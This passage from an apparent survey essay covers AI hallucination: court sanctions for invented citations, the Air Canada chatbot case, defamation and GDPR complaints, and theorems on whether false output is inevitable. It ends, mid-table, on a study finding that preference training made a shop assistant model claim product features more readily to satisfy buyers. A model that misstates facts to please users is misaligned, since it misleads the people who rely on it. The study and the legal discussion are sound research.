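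A running total can only go up, so the number of new cases in each period is more informative, but the evidence on it is mixed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 for all of 2025. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026), however, reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first quarter was very high. It is too early to say whether the fall will last, and the database may not yet include some recent decisions.

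Publicly punishing a few lawyers did not end the practice. American entries in the database involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, long after *Mata* had made the risk well known. The database cannot show whether there would have been more without the penalties.

Penalties sometimes fail to stop invented citations. The National Law Review describes a New York lawsuit in which one side kept filing them after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting further motions. Invented citations appeared even in its brief opposing the other side's request for fees, and in June 2026 the judge awarded $85,056. But much of the misconduct was harassment, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary careless lawyer would respond to a penalty.

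Courts seem to be rewarding candour. Vaquill AI quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have faced lesser sanctions had she been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months and made a similar remark. This gives lawyers an incentive to admit errors quickly, which limits the damage, though the false citation has already reached the judge by then.

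### Companies that offer chatbots to the public

The lawyer with *Marlow* had a professional duty to check, but airline customers have no such duty, as a small Canadian case about bereavement fares shows.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with that policy.

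In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat window.

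Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its web page should be more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. With interest and fees, the award came to about 812 Canadian dollars.

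The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation predated ChatGPT's public release and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Rivers could hold the airline responsible without knowing whether the false sentence came from next-token prediction or from an employee who had typed the wrong rule into a script, because the airline had chosen to publish it and was in the best position to know its own policy.

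Reasonable reliance explains much of the difference between Moffatt and Schwartz. Schwartz submitted a chatbot's output to a court under a rule that required him to investigate it. Moffatt asked a company about its own fares, and most people would consider that enough investigation.

### Defamation claims against developers

Moffatt chose to use the chatbot, but a chatbot can also harm someone who didn't, by stating something false about them to other people. The obvious legal claim is then defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation.

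Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and it generated a false account in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had a copy of the real complaint and soon found that the story was untrue, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent and had suffered no loss.

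The negligence point matters most for the wider dispute. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system that it knew could produce falsehoods. The court said this was not enough, because it would make a developer liable no matter how careful the developer had been. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. Engineers' work to measure and reduce errors can therefore become evidence in a developer's defence.

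*Walters* was a weak test of the broader question, because the only person who read the false statement did not believe it. A later claimant, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric, sued Google in 2025 over a statement in a search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it claims to have lost customers as a result. If it can prove that, Google will find it much harder to argue that nobody believed the output. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on who was liable. Starbuck sued Google separately in October 2025.

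### Accuracy in European law

European data protection law offers a different route, because it applies even if nobody believed the falsehood. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that handle personal data must keep it accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them.

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates of birth for a public figure, much as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain output, which would also have suppressed other information about the man. A company can correct one line in a customer database, but a model may have no corresponding line for a wrong birthday. In response, noyb argued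 that a company which cannot comply with the law should not use the system to produce information about people.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped producing the story once it could search the web, but argued that the false information might remain inside the model. It asked the regulator to order the information deleted and to impose a fine.

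Warnings may help a developer less here than they did in Georgia. A taskforce of European data protection regulators wrote in 2024 that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It noted that people are likely to take the output as accurate whatever the system's purpose. This guidance is not a ruling on either complaint, but it shows a disagreement over whether a company can meet its duty by warning people about errors or must also prevent or correct them.

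Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use. The category includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret the law, but not every chatbot that a lawyer might consult, so *Marlow* could pass through a product that Article 15 does not cover.

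These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Until the duties start, a person harmed by a false statement in Europe has to rely mainly on other law, such as data protection, contract or defamation.

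### A proposed duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that these laws leave a gap. They are concerned about careless speech, meaning confident and plausible output that contains subtle errors, misleading references or bias. Holmen could see at once that the story about him was false, but careless speech is harder to catch. A summary might leave out the main objection to a theory, or present a disputed figure as settled, and no single reader would lose enough to sue. Wachter and her colleagues think the damage to science, education and public debate builds up over many such answers.

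They reviewed European human rights law, the AI Act, and the rules on online platforms and product liability, and found duties to tell the truth only in particular sectors. They conclude that developers should have a legal duty to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth. They draw on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, which people also consult expecting reliable information. They also cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's top civil court that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it had notice of them. The court did not excuse the company on the grounds that an automatic process had generated the suggestions from what other people typed.

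The precedent supports part of the proposal, because it shows that generating a statement automatically is not in itself a defence. But the duty arose only after a complaint about a particular suggestion. Wachter and her co-authors want developers to act before anyone complains, even when a statement may not defame anyone.

One objection to a general duty of truth for chatbots is that it would let the state penalise statements that a newspaper columnist could freely publish. In most democracies people may say many false things without breaking the law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as wholly outside constitutional protection. A defender of the duty can reply that it would apply to the design of a commercial product,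 and that the law already holds doctors and financial advisers to a higher standard than columnists. But users also have an interest in receiving information, and a developer afraid of fines might make its model refuse questions about politics or religion.

If the duty means that every statement must be true, it is also infeasible, since no developer can promise that for open questions. The proposal is easier to defend as a duty of care, under which a developer must take reasonable steps such as linking claims to sources, showing doubt and correcting known errors. The question would then be which steps are reasonable, and courts regularly decide that for other products. Error rates could serve as evidence, but regulators who looked only at them would run into the accuracy paradox, the claim that pursuing accuracy alone can leave other harms in place or make them worse.

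It is much harder to say who would judge the truth. For *Marlow*, there is a record of decided cases to consult. For the causes of a war or the merits of a diet, a regulator would have to choose between sources, and a government could use that power to protect its own version of events. Leaving the choice to developers gives private companies the power that worries Mittelstadt. The paper instead proposes open, democratic processes that give the public a say in how models treat such questions. This would make the choice more legitimate but not necessarily more accurate, because a majority can be wrong about a fact. The proposal is also least developed where people disagree most. The case for the duty is therefore strongest where an accepted record exists, even though careless speech is a concern because so much of it lies outside such records.

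### Whether legal duties mean the problem is not technical

Hallucination can still be a technical problem even though courts have treated it as a failure of duty. A badly designed brake valve is a technical fault, even though the manufacturer may have to pay a driver injured when the brakes fail. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, applies the same approach to software. A person injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This liability depends on a defect, so it is hardly evidence that there is none. However, the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not a lost lawsuit or a ruined reputation, which are the usual results of the false statements described here.

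The opposite inference is equally weak. Even if hallucination had an entirely technical cause, LoDuca would still have signed a filing without reading the cases it cited.

Legal duties and technical facts affect each other, though, because what counts as reasonable care depends on which precautions are available and what they cost. Brennan reminded lawyers in *Dec* that checking is "easier now than ever", because they can submit a whole brief to a legal database to check its citations. As such tools get cheaper, a lawyer who does not use them has less of an excuse, and perhaps so does a vendor who leaves them out of its product.

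Vendors have so far faced little of this pressure in the citation cases. A fair complaint is that courts punish the people who used these systems but not the companies that sold them. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, 466 list the tool only as implied or unidentified, by Vaquill AI's count. Courts examine the lawyer's conduct publicly and in detail, but in most cases nobody establishes which product generated the false citation.

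Lawyers also cannot avoid the problem by buying professional software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product sold for legal work, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. A lawyer who pays for such a product might reasonably think she has already taken a precaution.

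Judges start with the lawyer for practical reasons. She is in the courtroom, she signed the filing, and Rule 11 gives the judge power over her. She can also check a citation in a few minutes, so the duty to do so is not unreasonable. The vendor is usually not a party to the case, and its contract may disclaim liability, which is one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996.

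But this defence works only for users who can check. It does not help Holmen, who could do nothing about what ChatGPT told other people, and it helps Miller less than it helps a large law firm. A $3,000 fine gives one lawyer a reason to be careful next time, but it gives the vendor little reason to add a database check.

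## Whether falsehoods can be eliminated, from 2023

Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that seem to show that no developer can prevent hallucination. If so, a company that sells a chatbot would have a good excuse for *Marlow*. Some people have concluded from the theorems that hallucination is not merely a bug, but the theorems rest on quite different assumptions and don't all define hallucination the same way.

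### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) assumed better training conditions than any developer has. All the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and nobody asks the model a misleading question. They considered only arbitrary facts, such as whether a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to new posts about other people's lunches. If it generates such posts, nearly all of them will be false, because most of the lunches it could describe never happened.

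How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of gap. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates the share of future facts that do not appear in it. A good predictor assigns about that much total probability to unseen statements. Most of that probability goes to falsehoods, because most unseen statements are false and the predictor cannot distinguish them from the true ones.

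With a probability of at least 99%, the following holds:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated, as the term is used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about as often, on average, in real text. This concerns how often the model produces a statement, rather than its confidence that the statement is true.

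The formula also assumes that no unseen statement is more likely than another to be true. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this assumption, and a model could learn her habits and hallucinate less. Where the assumptions hold, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises its training facts and mixes in random unseen statements. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than M.

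For birthdays, however, the formula is nearly useless. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82. Without the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to appear in text, that term also grows with the number of documents. According to *Innovation* (2026), which adds lower bounds of its own, this weaker version becomes vacuous once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact, which for birthdays would take a few hundred documents. The formula is much more useful for lunches, because the possible falsehoods about them vastly outnumber the facts.

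### The "Is it valid?" test

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this work to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. In their "Is it valid?" task, a program is given a statement and labels it valid or an error. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are drawn at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do this task by labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of those errors.

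The model's mistakes on this test then set a minimum for its mistakes in writing:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The symbol δ measures miscalibration at a single point, as the difference between the share of real text and the share of its own output that the model would label valid.

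Suppose the model labels 10% of birthday statements wrongly. For each person there are two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If δ is zero, the bound is

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

so at least 19.5% of what the model writes about birthdays is false. If δ is 0.05, the minimum falls to 14.5%. If δ is 0.195 or more, the formula guarantees no errors at all.

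The factor of 2 arises because real text supplies only half the test. If all the model's mistakes are true statements that it rejects, and these make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of real text. If the model is calibrated, statements it rejects also make up 20% of its own output. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 20% must be false. False statements that the model accepts also count double. A false date makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above 1/|E|.

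A base model is likely to have a small δ. If it gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, and pretraining consists of adjustments of this kind.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. They point out that people also speak one word at a time. Cleaning the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove the pressure toward these errors, because the bound already assumes clean text and allows for such examples.

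The same paper gives a bound for arbitrary facts that works for birthdays:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the set. Each question has one correct answer that can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum falls further below 20% when there are fewer examples. With δ at zero, it is 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million.

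The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, so its errors need not fall on them. Those birthdays only indicate how many others are missing, as with the birdwatcher's species. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 version that models rarely get capitals wrong. They also report there that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between the singleton rate and errors.

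Other errors that the theory covers disappeared long ago. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. Engineers solved this by building models that use more of the text. A minimum error rate proven for one kind of model may therefore not apply to its successor.

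### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion from the theory of what computers can compute. They imagine a formal world in which a function f gives exactly one correct output for every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input. This is much broader than producing plausible falsehoods, because it covers any mismatch, including wrong sums and unfinished lists. Taken literally, it even covers "I don't know", although Xu and colleagues later accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

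Their proof uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models of a given kind, at every stage of training, so a model that has seen one more example is simply another entry on the list. They also list every possible question and imagine a table of every model's answer to every question. Then they construct the correct answers by going down the diagonal and changing each entry. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

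| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere, however long the list is. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues let answers be any string of text and choose the correct answer to question n so that it differs from the answers of models 1 to n. The result applies to any model that a computer can run, because a single model is a list of one.

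The proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth to contradict them. It shows that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model would get wrong, but not that the correct answers in our world are such a set. Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by saying that the formal world is part of the real one. That does not follow for the facts people usually ask about, such as whether a court decided *Marlow*, because those facts do not depend on what any chatbot answers.

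They also name some real tasks that existing models cannot do, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are more than a billion such strings at length 30, and the time needed to list them grows exponentially with length, while the running time of existing models grows only polynomially, which is much slower. This is a real limit, but failing to finish such a list is not much like inventing a court case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not account for hallucinations on problems that a model can compute. Yet their example of real losses is the Air Canada case, which concerned a simple fare rule.

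Even more importantly in practice, they concede that their theorem for all computable models does not apply if a model gets information about f from outside its training examples, as chatbots with retrieval do.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) formalise a trade-off between validity and breadth, which Kalai and colleagues summarise. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that always named *Ashby*, the genuine precedent in the earlier example, would avoid false citations but would not help a lawyer who needed a different case. The loss of breadth may be acceptable for citations, since nobody wants software to invent them, but it would matter more when the lawyer wants help drafting an argument.

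### Systems that never hallucinate

People who cite Kalai and Vempala's title tend to overlook its first word, "Calibrated". The two researchers wrote that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They expected post-training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated. Their formula allows for this, because each point of miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate by one point.

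Kalai and colleagues go further and describe a system that does not hallucinate. It looks up answers in a fixed database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to anything else. It never states a falsehood, provided the database is correct.

This example refutes the claim that every question-answering system must hallucinate. It also makes the diagonal argument look odd. Xu and colleagues hold that any model which answers a question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. For a calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. They would presumably exempt the calculator because its rules count as outside knowledge, but a chatbot with a legal database could arguably be exempt for the same reason.

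In the birthday example with 10% misclassification, the statistical bound allows err to be zero only if δ, the measure of miscalibration, is at least 0.195. Kalai and colleagues write that post-trained models should be poorly calibrated, but this may only mean that the model writes "I don't know" much more often than people do in the training text. Such a model predicts text less accurately, but it may still judge very well whether its own answers are right.

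The theorem applies to calibrated base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Those models still hallucinate, partly because common tests reward guessing, but this explanation does not imply that hallucination is mathematically necessary.

### Errors that are infinite in number but rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, in which every model fails on the same set of correct answers. They reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question longer than 20 words is wrong on infinitely many questions, but only about one question in a million is that long.

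They prove that developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like with enough good training data, a suitable training method and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The proof holds even when a question has several acceptable answers, and it requires no assumptions about grammar, meaning or the nature of truth.

The result is general because it makes no assumptions, but this also means that "enough" training data is a very large amount. If answers need not follow any pattern, a model cannot work out one answer from others, so its training data must cover nearly all the questions people are likely to ask. For example, a person's birthday cannot be worked out from other people's birthdays, and no collection of text contains them all.

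Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's bound because they say it concerns training data that differs from the real world, which isn't quite right. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text comes from the same distribution as later text, and their model errs because it has seen only a finite sample. The two results are compatible, since a larger sample generally leaves fewer facts unseen. How much adding text would help is an empirical question, but there is some reason for pessimism. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. If this is true of birthdays, adding more text of the same kind will not help much, and letting the model look facts up is more promising.

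### From "inevitable" to "not technical"

Cossio concludes from the computability theorem that the aim should be to reduce and manage hallucination, using retrieval and human intervention, rather than eliminate it. This advice is sensible, and would be even if elimination were possible but very expensive. Xu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody should let a model make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as a knowledge base or human control. They also want regulation to stop people from using models for tasks beyond the models' abilities. Both proposals are reasonable, but the ordinary error rates of current models support them better than the theorem does, since it relies on a ground truth constructed to contradict every model.

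An error rate that can never reach zero may still be an entirely technical matter, as it is on a noisy communication line. Suppose a line flips one bit in ten at random. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five copies it is about 0.9%, and no number of copies brings it to zero. Claude Shannon's coding theorem, which Suzuki and colleagues use as their comparison, shows that with better codes engineers can make errors as rare as they like without slowing transmission further, as long as they stay below the line's capacity. Some errors remain possible, but few people would call noise on the line a social problem for that reason.

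The comparison is imperfect because the sender knows the message, so each copy gives the receiver new information. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess again or repeat the same wrong date. Retrieval is closer to a second copy of the message because it adds information from outside the model. This difference affects which remedies will work, but choosing among them is still an engineering problem.

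Suzuki and colleagues also argue that if hallucination causes trouble in practice, people should attribute it to the data or the algorithm and not to an innate limit. This weakens any excuse a vendor might base on these theorems. A company that could have checked *Marlow* against a database can hardly blame a theorem for the error. It might still argue that it took reasonable care, but that would depend on what it did.

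The argument from "hallucination is inevitable" to "hallucination is a social problem" needs a further premise, that somebody has to decide which of the remaining errors to accept. This premise is very plausible. If a legal research service answers a million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, it gives 1,000 false answers a day, and no theorem can determine whether that is tolerable or who should bear the consequences. Suzuki and colleagues themselves say that the practical significance of rare errors can depend on the field of use.

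But the premise would hold even if every theorem about inevitable hallucination were false. The system with the fixed database makes no errors, but somebody still had to decide that it should leave almost every question unanswered. A developer who adds more questions, or lets the system guess when it is 95% sure, is making the same kind of decision.

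## The dispute over the word and over blame, from 2023

Critics of the word "hallucination" argue that it affects how people explain a false statement and whom they blame for it. The choice of word doesn't affect whether a theorem about such errors is true.

### Perception, illness and malfunction

To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. *The Truth About ChatGPT’s ‘Hallucination’*, a 2023 opinion article in The Wire Science by the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, gives the example of a person who hears voices when nobody is present and comes to believe that a higher power is sending messages. In that case, a false impression leads to a false belief. A chatbot has no impression of anything when it generates *Marlow*, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that the model has beliefs in the conventional sense.

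Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo objected in 2023 that "hallucination" is also the psychiatric term for a symptom. Patients who have that symptom may not welcome being compared to software that makes up court cases.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu object mainly that "hallucination" implies a malfunction. If ChatGPT outputs the claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they argue, it is working as designed, because its designers built it to produce a plausible reply and to guess when the training data doesn't cover the question.

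They consider "confabulation" a better term, though not a good one. A patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with a false recollection without knowing it. Unlike "hallucination", the word doesn't imply perception, and it points to gaps in the training data, which fits errors about birthdays and other rare facts. But it still implies that the falsehood is a symptom of something broken, and that the model's correct answers are memories in the human sense. Work on semantic entropy also uses the word more narrowly, only for falsehoods that vary from one attempt to the next.

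*Machine Mirages* (Tembine, 2025) reviews papers that argue for "confabulation", "fabrication", "bullshit" and "botshit", and finds no consensus on what the terms mean. Some of the definitions contradict each other. To resolve this, Tembine mathematically defines more than thirty kinds of error, including the "semiotic Frankenstein effect". The paper also calls these errors pathologies, which brings back the suggestion of illness that Bergstrom and Ogbunu wanted to avoid.

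### The argument for "bullshit"

Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that a town's people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true, so he could be right only by luck.

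Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, worked this into a full argument in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Speech or text is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
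4. If it has intentions, its design shows what they are. Developers built it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, and such text may be true or false.
5. Either way, its output is bullshit.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to sound as though he has. They think ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like a normal conversational partner, and such a function might count as an intention. They admit that this claim depends on controversial views about minds.

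The three philosophers explain their objection to "hallucination" more simply in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. The way ChatGPT produces text never connects it directly to the world, so nothing unusual happens when the text is false. The same process produces both *Marlow* and the genuine precedent, *Ashby*. The philosophers conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

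This is a convincing argument against calling hallucination a malfunction. It also gives the lawyer a reason to check the citations that look right as carefully as those that look odd. But producing true and false statements by the same process does not prove indifference to the truth. A weather service uses the same equations for its correct and incorrect forecasts, and nobody concludes that it doesn't care whether they are right. The charge of indifference depends on whether people designed the process to get things right.

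A similar difficulty arises if the program has no intentions. A pocket calculator has none either, so by the same reasoning it is indifferent to the truth, and its answer to 3 + 8 would be bullshit. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate a version of this objection. They agree that a rock, which cannot care about anything, is not a bullshitter, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements. A calculator arguably does too. They could answer that its designers wanted correct sums, whereas ChatGPT's designers wanted convincing text, but then the whole argument depends on the claim about design.

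That claim was more accurate for early chatbots than it is now. It still fits pretraining, but later training can penalise falsehoods. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also pointed out that chatbots still made many errors when connected to a search engine or a mathematics program. By late 2025, however, several models with a search tool answered most test questions correctly. Developers are trying to make models accurate, and how far they have succeeded is an empirical question.

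### Indifference without aims

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, sets two conditions for when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea. The critic must understand what language models are and how they work, and must be able to recognise bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe how the models work well enough, but it is much less clear that they meet the second condition, since Frankfurt was writing about people.

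*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* takes one summary of Frankfurt's view from the philosopher Andreas Stokke. On this summary, a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and to what the audience believes, but intends the audience to think that she is not bullshitting. A chatbot can hardly intend to conceal anything unless it has intentions at all, and even "indifferent" normally describes someone who could have cared. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website for researchers, accordingly objects that the argument applies Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent.

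Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, which avoids the problem of intention. But this definition leaves out much of what makes Frankfurt's bullshitter blameworthy, namely that he could have checked and chose not to.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu instead locate the intention in the developers. On their account, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade without taking care to make its output true. This is easier to test, since a company's training methods and internal records would show how much care it took. It also means the accusation could be fair to one developer and unfair to another.

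*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* also argues that bullshit does not require a human intention. It says a model can bullshit by answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that a model with suitable guardrails can avoid this. This makes bullshit partly an engineering problem. A legal chatbot that looked up *Marlow* before displaying it would at least have assessed whether the case existed.

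In the talk *Output first*, Jeremy Wyatt proposes judging the quality of models' output instead of their attitudes. This would avoid the argument about whether software can be indifferent. It would also return the discussion to something close to ordinary error measurement, and to the difficulty of deciding what counts as good output.

### Measuring indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote in Scientific American that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's output with any internal representation. GPT-4's good calibration before preference training and the partial success of semantic entropy are evidence against this claim. The same process produces *Ashby* and *Marlow*, but researchers can often detect a difference in the numbers inside it.

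A signal of this kind does not show that the model's answers depend on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised an index to measure whether they do. For each statement, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability p that it gives to the statement being true. They call this its internal belief. They then record whether the model claims in its ordinary reply that the statement is true. The index is

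Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (p̄₁ − p̄₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here p̄₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, p̄₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Because r is a correlation, the index is near 0 when claims follow the internal probabilities closely and near 1 when the two are unrelated.

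Suppose a model assigns four citations probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being real. The table shows four ways it might describe them to the lawyer.

| Internal probability | Honest | Lying | Indifferent | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | real | invented | real | real |
| 0.8 | real | invented | invented | real |
| 0.2 | invented | real | invented | real |
| 0.1 | invented | real | real | invented |
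| Correlation r | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.35 |

The lying model scores as low as the honest one because its claims still depend on the probabilities, only in reverse. This fits Frankfurt's distinction. The overclaiming model shows a weakness of the index. It scores well above zero even though its claims never contradict the order of its probabilities and only its threshold for calling a citation real is low. A rise in the index may therefore reflect a greater readiness to answer yes as well as indifference.

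To test the effect of preference training, Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop. A buyer wants a particular feature and can see only the prices of three products, while the model, acting as the shop's assistant, has information about their features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether this information showed the feature as present, absent or unspecified, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed. They compared two small models from Meta before and after preference training that aimed at the buyer's immediate satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

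| Information given to the model | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
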